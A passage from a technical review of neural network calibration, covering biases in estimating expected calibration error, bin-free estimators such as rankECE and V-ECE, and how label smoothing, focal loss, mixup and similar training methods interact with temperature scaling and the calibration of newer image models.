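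By the same formula, a perfectly calibrated network has an estimated ECE of about 1% when 10,000 test images are spread fairly evenly over 15 bins. The ResNet's 16.5% on CIFAR-100 in the 2017 results is far above that. But its values after temperature scaling (1.26%) and vector scaling (1.32%) are hard to distinguish from perfect calibration, and the difference between them is not evidence that either method is better.

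Two papers in meteorology and climate science proposed a correction in 2012 for the squared version of the error. It subtracts the estimated chance variation from each bin's squared gap:

corrected squared gap = (accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n − 1)

On average, chance adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064 to the squared gap in the bin of 25 predictions, and the correction subtracts the same amount. The corrected error of a calibrated classifier therefore averages zero, although it can be negative on a particular sample. Kumar and colleagues proved that with B bins of similar size, the uncorrected estimate needs a test set that grows roughly in proportion to B, while the corrected estimate needs one that grows with √B. The corrected estimate still misses miscalibration that cancels within a bin.

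### Measuring the bias by simulation

On real data the true calibration error is unknown, so the bias of an estimate is unknown too. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, addressed this with simulated data. They took the published outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each network they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, so they could calculate the calibration error exactly, draw simulated test sets of any size and compare the estimates from those sets with the exact value.

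One simulation used a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were distributed like those of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. On samples of 200 predictions, the usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins was consistently large, although the true error was zero. The bias was worst for well-calibrated models, because the estimate cannot be negative and chance can only raise it from zero.

Estimates of expected calibration error were consistently less biased with bins containing equal numbers of predictions than with bins of equal width. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 make most of their predictions with a confidence near 1. Equal-width bins put nearly all of these in the top bin and leave too few predictions in the lower bins to estimate their accuracies well.

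Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins, called ECE-sweep. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins hold too few examples for the trend to outweigh chance. Averaged over the simulations of realistic networks, ECE-sweep's bias was about 30% smaller than that of the corrected estimator described above, but the corrected estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models.

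The choice of estimator also affected which correction method looked best. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues chose between histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. The usual ECE led to the same choice as their fitted curves for three networks, and ECE-sweep did so for seven. The simulations somewhat favour ECE-sweep because every fitted accuracy curve rises with confidence, as ECE-sweep assumes.

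In the simulations, calibration tests based on the usual ECE and on ECE-sweep both needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true calibration error of 2% at a 5% false-alarm rate. With fewer than 500 predictions, neither reliably detected an error below 10%.

### Comparisons that depend on the estimator

A bias of the same size for every model would leave their ranking unchanged. But Minderer and colleagues showed that the sampling bias depends on accuracy. For the squared gap in a bin of n predictions it equals

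Var(correctness − confidence) / n

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance is small if the model is nearly always right, or if its confidence rises and falls with its correctness. More accurate models therefore tend to get a smaller upward bias. Suppose two classifiers are perfectly calibrated, one always with a confidence of 0.9 and the other always with 0.7. With 100 predictions per bin, their expected gaps are 0.024 and 0.037, so the more accurate one appears better calibrated.

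Minderer and colleagues showed that the number of bins can change which models appear better calibrated. They compared ResNets that differed in size and in the amount and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on ImageNet was almost a linear function of classification error, but whether it rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins. The sampling bias grows with the number of bins and is larger for less accurate models, so adding bins makes more accurate models look better calibrated by comparison. They suggest judging models on accuracy and ECE together. The set of models that no other model beat on both measures rarely changed with the estimator.

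Nixon and colleagues tested how far the ranking of correction methods depends on the measure. They varied five choices:

- equal-width or equal-count bins
- only the top class or all classes
- pooled predictions or a separate calculation for each class
- all probabilities or only those above 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

This gives 32 measures, which they used to rank eight correction methods for one wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table shows the ranks of three methods under five of the measures.

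| Measure | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| ECE calculated for each class | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ECE for each class, squared gaps | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| All probabilities, for each class, equal-width bins | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| All probabilities, for each class, equal-count bins | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Changing from absolute to squared gaps moved one method from first place to last. Temperature scaling came first on only four of the 32 measures, and all four pooled the top-class confidences in equal-width bins, as the ordinary ECE does. However, ranks do not show how large the differences were, and with a single network, many of the differences could be due to chance.

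Nixon and colleagues recommend equal-count bins because the rankings changed less with them when the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. They also recommend squared gaps, but the evidence for this is mixed, since absolute gaps gave more stable rankings in the same test.

### Top-label, class-wise and full calibration

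With more than two classes, calibration can mean at least three things. Top-label calibration, which the ECE measures, concerns only the confidence in the predicted class. Class-wise calibration requires each class to occur in 30% of the cases where the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3, and likewise for all other probabilities. Full calibration, defined over the whole list of probabilities, is treated in *Evaluating Model Calibration in Classification* (Vaicenavicius et al., 2019). For example, among inputs that receive the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three classes must occur in exactly those proportions.

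To show why the lower probabilities matter, Kumar and colleagues describe a system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Treatment may depend on the 10% estimate, but top-label calibration assesses only the highest probability.

Full calibration is stricter than the other two combined. Suppose a classifier gives each of the following six lists equally often:

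| Stated probabilities | Actual frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |

The confidence is always 0.5, and the predicted class is right half the time, so the classifier is top-label calibrated. It is also class-wise calibrated. For example, class 1 gets a probability of 0.5 in two of the lists, and its frequencies there are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. But two of the probabilities in every list are wrong by 0.1.

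The stricter notions are harder to measure. Checking full calibration requires bins for whole lists of probabilities. If each probability is rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible lists for ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so most bins would be empty.

Estimating class-wise calibration requires binning only one probability at a time, but it divides the data among the classes. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning lowered the ordinary ECE from 6.7% to 1.5%, but lowered the class-wise ECE only from 22% to 18%. Part of this difference is real, because pooling the classes lets their errors cancel. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so sampling error probably accounts for much of both class-wise figures.

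Measures that include all probabilities have a further problem on datasets with many classes, where most probabilities are close to zero and their tiny gaps dilute the average. Nixon and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out probabilities below 0.01.

Papers that report a calibration metric under the same name may have measured different quantities. Nixon and colleagues defined "static calibration error" as the average of the binned errors of the individual classes. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), widely used code under that name computes a different quantity, which aggregates the classes.

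### Why no estimator always works

Even a large test set and well-chosen bins do not guarantee an accurate estimate. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a theorem for two-class forecasts that can take any value in some interval around c. For any estimator of the average squared gap and any test set size, there is a data distribution for which the estimator's expected value is wrong by at least about c(1 − c)/2.

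Suppose all the forecasts in a test set lie very close to 0.5 and no two are equal. In one case, the event occurs half the time at every forecast value, so the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, the event always occurs at some exact values, such as 0.50013, and never at others, such as 0.50014, with no regular pattern. The test set looks the same in both cases because no forecast repeats. But the average squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency of the event at that forecast is near zero in the first case and about 0.25 in the second, so any estimate must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of them.

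Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like the second case. Estimation works to the extent that accuracy changes gradually with confidence, which a test set cannot fully verify.

### Limiting the outputs to a few values

The problem disappears if the classifier produces only a few distinct probabilities, because each of them then occurs many times in the test set. Histogram binning produces such outputs but needs a lot of calibration data. Kumar and colleagues combined it with a fitted curve in a method they call the scaling-binning calibrator. It splits the calibration set into three parts:

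1. Fit a simple curve, such as Platt scaling, to the first part.
2. Apply the curve to the second part, and choose bins that each hold the same number of corrected probabilities.
3. Apply the curve to the third part, and replace every corrected probability in a bin with the bin's average.

Histogram binning averages the outcomes in each bin, while the scaling-binning calibrator averages the curve's values, which vary much less. In the earlier bin of 25 examples, histogram binning had a standard error of 0.08. If the curve's values are spread evenly between 0.78 and 0.82, their average has a standard error of 0.002.

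To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of examples proportional to B/ε². The scaling-binning calibrator needs a number proportional to 1/ε² + B, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the chosen family of curves contains a well-calibrated one. If it does not, the result may still be miscalibrated, but the error can be measured on a test set.

With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10 and 100 bins per class, the method's class-wise calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. On ImageNet, its top-label error was one-fifth of histogram binning's. Like histogram binning, the method discards the differences between predictions in the same bin, but Kumar and colleagues proved that this loss is small when there are many bins.

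### Distance from calibration

Even the true ECE can change abruptly when the predictions barely change. Take two equally common inputs, one of which always belongs to class 0 and the other always to class 1. A classifier that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it gives 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, class 1 never occurs at 0.49 and always occurs at 0.51. The ECE of the class 1 probabilities jumps from 0 to 0.49, although each prediction moved by only 0.01.

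Błasiok and colleagues proposed a measure without such jumps in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2023). This measure, the distance from calibration, is how far a classifier's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated classifier. In the example it is at most 0.01, because changing both predictions back to 0.5 restores calibration. The smooth calibration error described earlier, which is about 0.005 here, is closely related to this distance.

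Błasiok and Nakkiran's SmoothECE (2024) replaces the bins with kernel smoothing. The estimate at each confidence is a weighted average that gives nearby predictions the most weight. The method chooses the width of the neighbourhood automatically and produces a reliability diagram. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *V-ECE* that the result is a smoothed quantity and not a bound on the true ECE.

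Whether the jump is a defect depends on the purpose. The ECE of 0.49 is correct in that someone who knew the pattern could replace 0.49 with 0 and 0.51 with 1 and always be right. The distance from calibration is more useful for judging whether small changes to the predictions would make them calibrated.

The binned ECE often avoids the jump because it averages within each bin, though this averaging also hides miscalibration within the bin. With 15 equal-width bins, 0.49 and 0.51 share a bin and the estimate stays at zero. With ten bins, a boundary falls at 0.5 and the estimate also jumps to 0.49.

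### Estimators without bins

Because the true calibration error may be impossible to determine, two methods from 2026 estimate a value that does not exceed it on average.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates the average squared gap for two-class forecasts. It sorts the test cases by forecast, computes the residual (outcome minus forecast) for each case, and averages the products of neighbouring residuals:

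rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − f_i)(y_{i+1} − f_{i+1})

Neighbours have nearly the same forecast but independent outcomes. If the event occurs in 80% of the cases with forecasts near 0.9, the residuals (outcome minus forecast) average −0.1, and the product of two neighbours' residuals averages 0.01, which is the square of the gap between forecast and frequency. For calibrated forecasts, the products average zero. Squaring a single residual would not work, because the square would also include the chance variation of the outcome.

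The expected value of rankECE is never above the true squared error. It falls short by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the gap between frequency and forecast rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1. RankECE has no parameters to tune, and its expected value is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. But the general guarantee for a single sample is weak. With 10,000 cases, the estimate is within about 0.031 of its expected value with 95% probability, while a uniform gap of 10 percentage points gives a squared error of only 0.01. Real samples may vary much less than this worst-case bound allows.

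V-ECE estimates the ordinary ECE from the effect of a recalibration. For two classes, it fits a recalibration on part of the test set and uses it on the rest only to decide whether each forecast is too low or too high:

V-ECE = average of s × (outcome − forecast)

Here s is 1 if the recalibration raises the forecast and −1 if it lowers it. The average equals the size of the gap when the direction is right and minus that size when it is wrong, so wrong directions can only lower the expected estimate. A rough recalibration often suffices, because only its direction matters. By default, V-ECE uses temperature scaling followed by boosted trees, and it rotates the parts so that every case is used for evaluation once. It extends to full calibration with many classes, and for two classes it can report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

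Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data. To know the true error, they trained another model to predict the outcomes from each classifier's probabilities and drew new labels from that model. For the ordinary two-class ECE, the default V-ECE did not differ significantly in accuracy from 15 equal-count bins. Most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%.

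With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, but its estimates were typically only 72% of the true absolute error and 30% of the true squared error. Estimators that reused the data were better at ranking two-class models by ECE. These results may not apply to image networks, because the true errors in the benchmark come from a fitted model and many of the two-class classifiers were almost calibrated.

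### Confidence intervals and other scores

Researchers often give a bootstrap interval for the ECE. They draw many new test sets from the original with replacement, recompute the ECE on each, and report the range that contains, say, 90% of the values. Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling measures the variance of an estimate but not its bias. Resampling also adds bias, because it introduces its own chance variation. For the calibrated bin of 25 predictions, the expected gap is 0.064 in the original sample and about 0.09 in the resampled ones. A bootstrap interval that excludes zero is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

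A better test simulates a calibrated classifier. The analyst keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each prediction as correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of ECE values expected from perfect calibration on that test set. An observed ECE higher than 95% of the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

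Proper scoring rules such as NLL and the Brier score need no binning because they are plain averages over the test set. They also improve with accuracy, so a better score need not mean better calibration. But the drop in a score after recalibration, such as the fall of about 0.45 in the ResNet's NLL on CIFAR-100, measures only the calibration error that recalibration removed. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE, NLL and the Brier score led to broadly the same conclusions about families of image models.

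The ECE also gives equal weight to gaps of very different importance. Overconfidence of two percentage points means an error rate of 42% instead of 40% at a confidence of 0.60, but 3% instead of 1% at 0.99. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) proposes the calibrated size ratio, which adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong predictions and divides by the total number of predictions. It averages 1 for a calibrated classifier. In these two cases it would be 1.05 and 3, while the ECE is 0.02 in both.

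Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large ratio and an ECE below 1/n, where n is the number of predictions. This is possible because the ratio is sensitive to confident errors, which also makes it unstable. On a test set of 1,000, one wrong prediction at a confidence of 0.999999 adds 1,000 to the ratio. They also argue that low confidences dominate ECE because most predictions lie there, but the CIFAR-10 networks in Roelofs and colleagues' study made most of their predictions with high confidence.

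### What a calibration report should contain

An ECE is hard to interpret without the details of the measurement. A careful report gives:

- the notion of calibration (top-label, class-wise or full) and the formula or code, since papers use the same names for different measures
- the number of test predictions, the number and type of bins, and the ECE for several numbers of bins, preferably with equal counts
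- the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would have on a test set of that size
- a reliability diagram that shows how many predictions each bin holds
- accuracy, NLL and the Brier score, before and after temperature scaling fitted on separate data
- for comparisons between models, the uncertainty of the difference, calculated on the same test examples

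## Training methods that restrain confidence, and their conflict with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling shrinks a network's logits after training has inflated them. Researchers have also tried to prevent the inflation by changing the loss or the labels so that making logits very large lowers the training loss only slowly or not at all. Networks trained this way are often better calibrated than ordinary networks before temperature scaling, but ordinary networks sometimes have lower ECE after it.

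### Penalizing confident outputs

The most direct approach adds confidence itself to the loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, proposed it as a way to reduce overfitting:

loss = NLL − β × (entropy of the network's probabilities)

The penalty therefore grows as a network concentrates its probabilities on one class. With it, the loss on a correctly classified example is lowest at finite logits, and the position of that minimum depends heavily on β. With ten classes and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a confidence above 0.999, so the penalty barely restrains confidence. With 100 classes and β = 1, the loss is lowest at about 0.28.

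Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tried both settings on an 18-layer ResNet. ECE rose from 2.3% to 4.6% on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.1, and from 4.9% to 60% on CIFAR-100 with β = 1. The 60% is plausible, though it looks like a misprint. The network was right on 78% of the images, and training that aims at a confidence of 0.28 could well leave it underconfident by that much. In their wider comparison, the penalty generally reduced overconfidence.

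### Softening the labels

Label smoothing changes the targets. In ordinary training the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing replaces this with

target for class k = (1 − α) × y_k + α/K

where y_k is the ordinary target and K the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, which happens when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5. Any larger gap raises the loss.

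Engineers had used label smoothing to improve accuracy since about 2015. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) showed that it can also improve calibration. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, smoothing with α = 0.05 lowered ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%. On ImageNet, α = 0.1 lowered it from 7.1% to 3.5%. Temperature scaling networks trained without smoothing did slightly better on both, reaching 2.1% and 2.2%.

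Label smoothing can also reduce confidence too much. In Thulasidasan and colleagues' tests, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 2.3% to 8.9%, because the network trained without smoothing had little overconfidence to remove.

Mixup softens the labels and alters the images too. It blends two random training images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

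new image = λ × image A + (1 − λ) × image B

new label = λ × label A + (1 − λ) × label B

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Training draws a new λ each time from a distribution whose parameter, also called α, controls how strongly the images are mixed. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that mixup with α = 0.5 lowered the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.9% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy from 78.3% to 79.6%. With α = 1, accuracy was the same but ECE was 9.1%, because the network had become underconfident.

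To find out whether mixup's blended images or its soft labels mattered more, they blended the images but kept the hard label of the image with the larger share. The calibration benefit disappeared, which suggests that soft labels cause most of it. Blended images do help prevent memorization, and ECE did not rise even when training ran for 1,000 epochs. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* mentions an opposing argument that the uncertainty in the mixed inputs itself disturbs calibration, so mixup does not necessarily improve it.

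### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps the hard labels and gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with confidence. If p is the probability of the true class,

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. Mukhoti and colleagues explain its effect on calibration by comparing gradients. In the final layer, the gradient of focal loss equals the gradient of NLL multiplied by

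g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

For γ = 3, this factor is about 1.29 at p = 0.1, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. The network therefore learns difficult examples slightly faster than with cross-entropy, but the gradient that enlarges the logits almost vanishes once the true class has a probability of 0.9. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss sets no finite target for the logits, because the loss on a single example is still lowest at p = 1.

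On CIFAR-100, focal loss with γ = 3 lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 17.5% to 5.1%. A variant that uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise reached 4.5%. Neither reduced accuracy.

However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest for a forecast of about 0.65. A network that cannot memorize its training labels may therefore end up underconfident. A similar effect appeared in two-class film review classification, where focal loss with γ = 3 raised ECE from 7.4% to 16.1%. The best temperature after training was 0.5, so the logits needed to be doubled.

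### Losses that target calibration error

The ECE makes a poor training loss because its value jumps when a prediction crosses from one bin to the next. In 2018, Aviral Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain proposed a smooth substitute, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). It multiplies the residuals (correctness minus confidence) of each pair of examples in a training batch, as rankECE does for neighbouring forecasts, and weights each product by how similar the two confidences are. Soft calibration objectives, which Karandikar and colleagues introduced in 2021, let each prediction count partly towards several bins, so the binned error changes smoothly.

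In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, adding MMCE to the loss lowered the ECE of the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 only from 17.5% to 15.3%. Across 11 combinations of network and dataset, it lowered ECE in six and raised it in five. The penalty probably helps so little because it is computed on the training examples, and a network that has fitted their labels is already almost calibrated on them.

### Ordinary networks after temperature scaling

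Most of these comparisons set a restrained network against an uncorrected ordinary one. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) fitted a temperature to both kinds. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and an 8-layer convolutional network on news articles, five times each, and compared NLL with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the sum of the logits' absolute values. The table gives ECE before and after scaling.

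| Dataset | Ordinary NLL | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% / 0.72% | 1.84% / 1.35% | 1.85% / 1.22% | 1.01% / 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% / 0.95% | 2.72% / 2.54% | 2.93% / 2.71% | 3.00% / 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% / 1.35% | 2.27% / 1.37% | 8.07% / 3.92% | 2.34% / 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% / 3.11% | 5.85% / 5.22% | 13.31% / 2.71% | 3.82% / 3.77% |

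Before temperature scaling, the ordinary network was the worst calibrated on every dataset. After scaling, it had the lowest ECE on the three image datasets, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was far too small to be meaningful.

The experimental design somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Wang and colleagues tried five strengths of each method and kept the one with the lowest test ECE before scaling. This favors the restrained networks before scaling but puts them at a disadvantage after it, when a milder setting might have done better. They also used a strong focal loss on CIFAR-100 (γ = 5), which cut accuracy from 64.6% to 60.4%.

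### Lost information about which examples are hard

Wang and colleagues propose that restraining confidence during training erases differences between easy and hard examples. Networks usually learn easy examples first. While the network is still learning the hard ones, the regularizer already limits its confidence on the easy ones, so the two groups end up with similar logits.

To test this, they measured each training image's difficulty by the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. In ordinary networks, the top logits covered a wide range and partly reflected difficulty. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed them into a narrow range where images learned early and late overlapped. When they applied the best possible temperature at every epoch, the ECE that remained under label smoothing began to rise after about ten epochs on SVHN and CIFAR-10,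 and stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and larger.

To see the effect of such a loss, suppose a two-class network is right on 98% of easy images and 80% of hard ones, and the two groups are equally common. An ordinary network might give them margins of 7.8 and 2.8. It is overconfident on both groups, but a temperature of 2 corrects both. A restrained network that gives every image a margin of 2.1 has a confidence of 0.89 on all of them, and no temperature can separate the groups. Its NLL is 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the ordinary network after scaling.

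But the restrained network's ECE in this example is zero. Lost information raises the refinement error, which ECE doesn't measure, so the ECEs in the table are only indirect evidence for the mechanism. The reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 also suggest a second problem. Even after temperature scaling, the restrained networks were overconfident on their less confident predictions, and a single temperature cannot correct this uneven error. Histogram binning can, because it adjusts each confidence range separately. It lowered label smoothing's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, close to the ordinary network's 0.74%, so much of the gap after temperature scaling came from the uneven error.

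Müller and colleagues give separate evidence that smoothing discards information. They trained small "student" networks to copy the outputs of larger "teachers". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate (0.59%) than one trained with dropout (0.67%), which switches off random units during training. But the smoothed teacher's student had a higher error rate than the other student (0.91% against 0.74%). They found that smoothing packs each class into a tight cluster, which hides how much an image resembles the other classes. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes their conclusion, arguing that smoothing makes similar classes easier to tell apart and is compatible with this kind of copying.

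If confidence no longer reflects difficulty, it is also less useful for selective prediction, which relies on low confidence to catch mistakes. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues) reports that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose, and *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the finding to most methods of estimating confidence. Both results concern calibration methods as a group, so they support the suspicion about label smoothing but don't isolate its effect.

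### Restrained networks in an ensemble

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. Its confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and is lower whenever they disagree about the top class. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Both changes improve calibration when the members are overconfident, but they tend to make the ensemble underconfident when the members are already calibrated.

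Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining ensembles with data augmentation such as mixup can worsen calibration. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) reports a similar result in machine translation. Label smoothing improved the calibration of single models, but ensembles of these models were less well calibrated than the single models, and calibration worsened with each model added.

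### The case for doing both

Mukhoti and colleagues had already compared methods after temperature scaling. The focal loss variant with two values of γ had a lower ECE than NLL in all 11 combinations of network and dataset, though some differences were negligible, such as 1.07% against 1.09%. For the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE after scaling was 2.0% with this variant and 3.4% with NLL. Label smoothing had a higher ECE than NLL after scaling in all 11 combinations. The conflict that Wang and colleagues described therefore appears for label smoothing even in a paper by advocates of restraint, but focal loss can avoid it if it is mild enough to preserve accuracy.

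Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of restraint, an "inverse" focal loss that gives confident examples more weight. In most cases it made overconfidence worse before temperature scaling. After temperature scaling, the best degree of restraint depended on the dataset. Inverse focal loss beat NLL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 was best on the news articles.

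Tao and colleagues looked for this conflict across thousands of small network designs. On CIFAR-10, the networks' ranking by ECE before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with their ranking after it. They present this as an extension of Wang and colleagues' finding, but a trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Sampling error may also have weakened the correlation, because the networks differ little in ECE after scaling. The result still shows that ECE before scaling is a poor predictor of which network will be best calibrated after scaling.

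### Using the temperature to steer training

A method from 2026 builds temperature scaling into the training itself. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, control the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the logits can move when the input changes:

distance between two inputs' logits ≤ L × distance between the inputs

Dividing the logits by T also divides L by T. Chiron and colleagues therefore fit a temperature on a calibration set after every epoch and reset the limit:

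new L = old L / T

The limit, L, tightens when the network is overconfident and loosens when it is underconfident, until the temperature T is close to 1. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other. The calibration images then go back into the training set for a last round of training with L fixed.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting 18-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.8%, compared with 4.7% for ordinary training, 6.0% for label smoothing and 1.7% for focal loss. But another experiment with the same L gave 1.3%. The other networks also had no temperature scaling, which would probably have removed most of their calibration error. Accuracy was 86.6%, against 93.0% for ordinary training, which is a large loss if better calibration is the only benefit.

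LiST offers robustness in exchange. A low L guarantees that small changes to an image cannot alter the prediction. Temperature scaling cannot provide this guarantee because it shrinks the margin and L by the same factor. Under a standard attack that makes small changes to the images, the LiST network still classified 43% of them correctly, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network.

### When to regularize, rescale or do both

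If calibration is the only aim, and labelled data similar to what the model will see in use are available, ordinary training followed by temperature scaling is the better default. It does not reduce accuracy, and it matched or beat label smoothing in nearly every comparison above.

Restraining confidence during training makes most sense when nobody can correct the outputs afterwards. Even then, developers usually still need held-out data to choose the strength of the restraint. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best strength differed widely between datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it fell as the training set grew. A strength copied from another project can make a network as underconfident as it would otherwise have been overconfident, and several later image models trained with such methods are underconfident.

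Combining temperature scaling with a training method that restrains confidence is reasonable when the method has another benefit, as mixup does in raising accuracy. Carrell and colleagues expect data augmentation to improve calibration as well, to the extent that it narrows the gap between training and test error. When the two are combined, the strength of the training method should be chosen to minimize the NLL after temperature scaling, much as Berta and colleagues choose when to stop training, and the search for T must include values below 1. With an ensemble, the temperature should be fitted to the averaged probabilities, because calibrating each member first can make the ensemble underconfident.

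## Calibration of later image models

Guo and colleagues had reported that networks became more accurate and more overconfident at the same time, but in 2021 Minderer and colleagues at Google found that some of the most accurate new image models were also among the best calibrated. In 2025, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested an even newer generation in *Beyond Overconfidence* and found it underconfident.

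### Better calibration in 2021

Minderer and colleagues released calibration measurements for 180 models from 16 families, each tested on 79 datasets. Their paper concentrates on 28 models from eight families:

- Vision Transformers (ViT), which relate the patches of an image to each other through a mechanism called self-attention
- MLP-Mixer, which uses only ordinary fully connected layers
- BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections
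- ResNeXt-WSL, convolutional networks pretrained on the hashtags of social media images
- SimCLR, ResNets pretrained without labels
- CLIP, which learns from images paired with text and classifies ImageNet photographs from the class names alone
- EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, another convolutional family
- AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012

Pretraining here means a first round of training on a large, general dataset. Every model except CLIP was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, either after pretraining or as its only training.

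The researchers fitted temperatures on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 bins of 400 images each. By the formula given earlier, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 1.6 percentage points in a bin at 80% confidence and 0.6 points at 98%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

Before any correction, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT had lower error and lower ECE than AlexNet or the ImageNet networks of 2017. Most models were still slightly overconfident. Temperature scaling made the differences between model families clearer. At a given accuracy, ViT and MLP-Mixer had lower ECE than BiT, and BiT had lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT had an ECE of 1.85%, almost the same as the 1.86% for a temperature-scaled 152-layer ResNet in 2017, though the 2017 figure used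 15 bins. The calibration of the newer ResNets had therefore improved mainly in average confidence, which temperature scaling could have corrected anyway.

Guo and colleagues' finding about model size still held, but only weakly. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling but much lower error. One large ViT misclassified 11.8% of the images with an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one misclassified 19.4% with an ECE of 1.0%. Most users would prefer the larger model, and Minderer and colleagues' comparison of the harm from misclassification and miscalibration supports that choice. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception, as its larger models had both lower ECE and lower error.

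The amount of pretraining data made almost no difference to calibration. The table gives the ECE of two BiT models after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | 50 layers | 101 layers, triple width |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

These models also differed in how long they had trained, so further experiments varied one factor at a time. The number of images still had little consistent effect. Longer pretraining lowered the larger model's error from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

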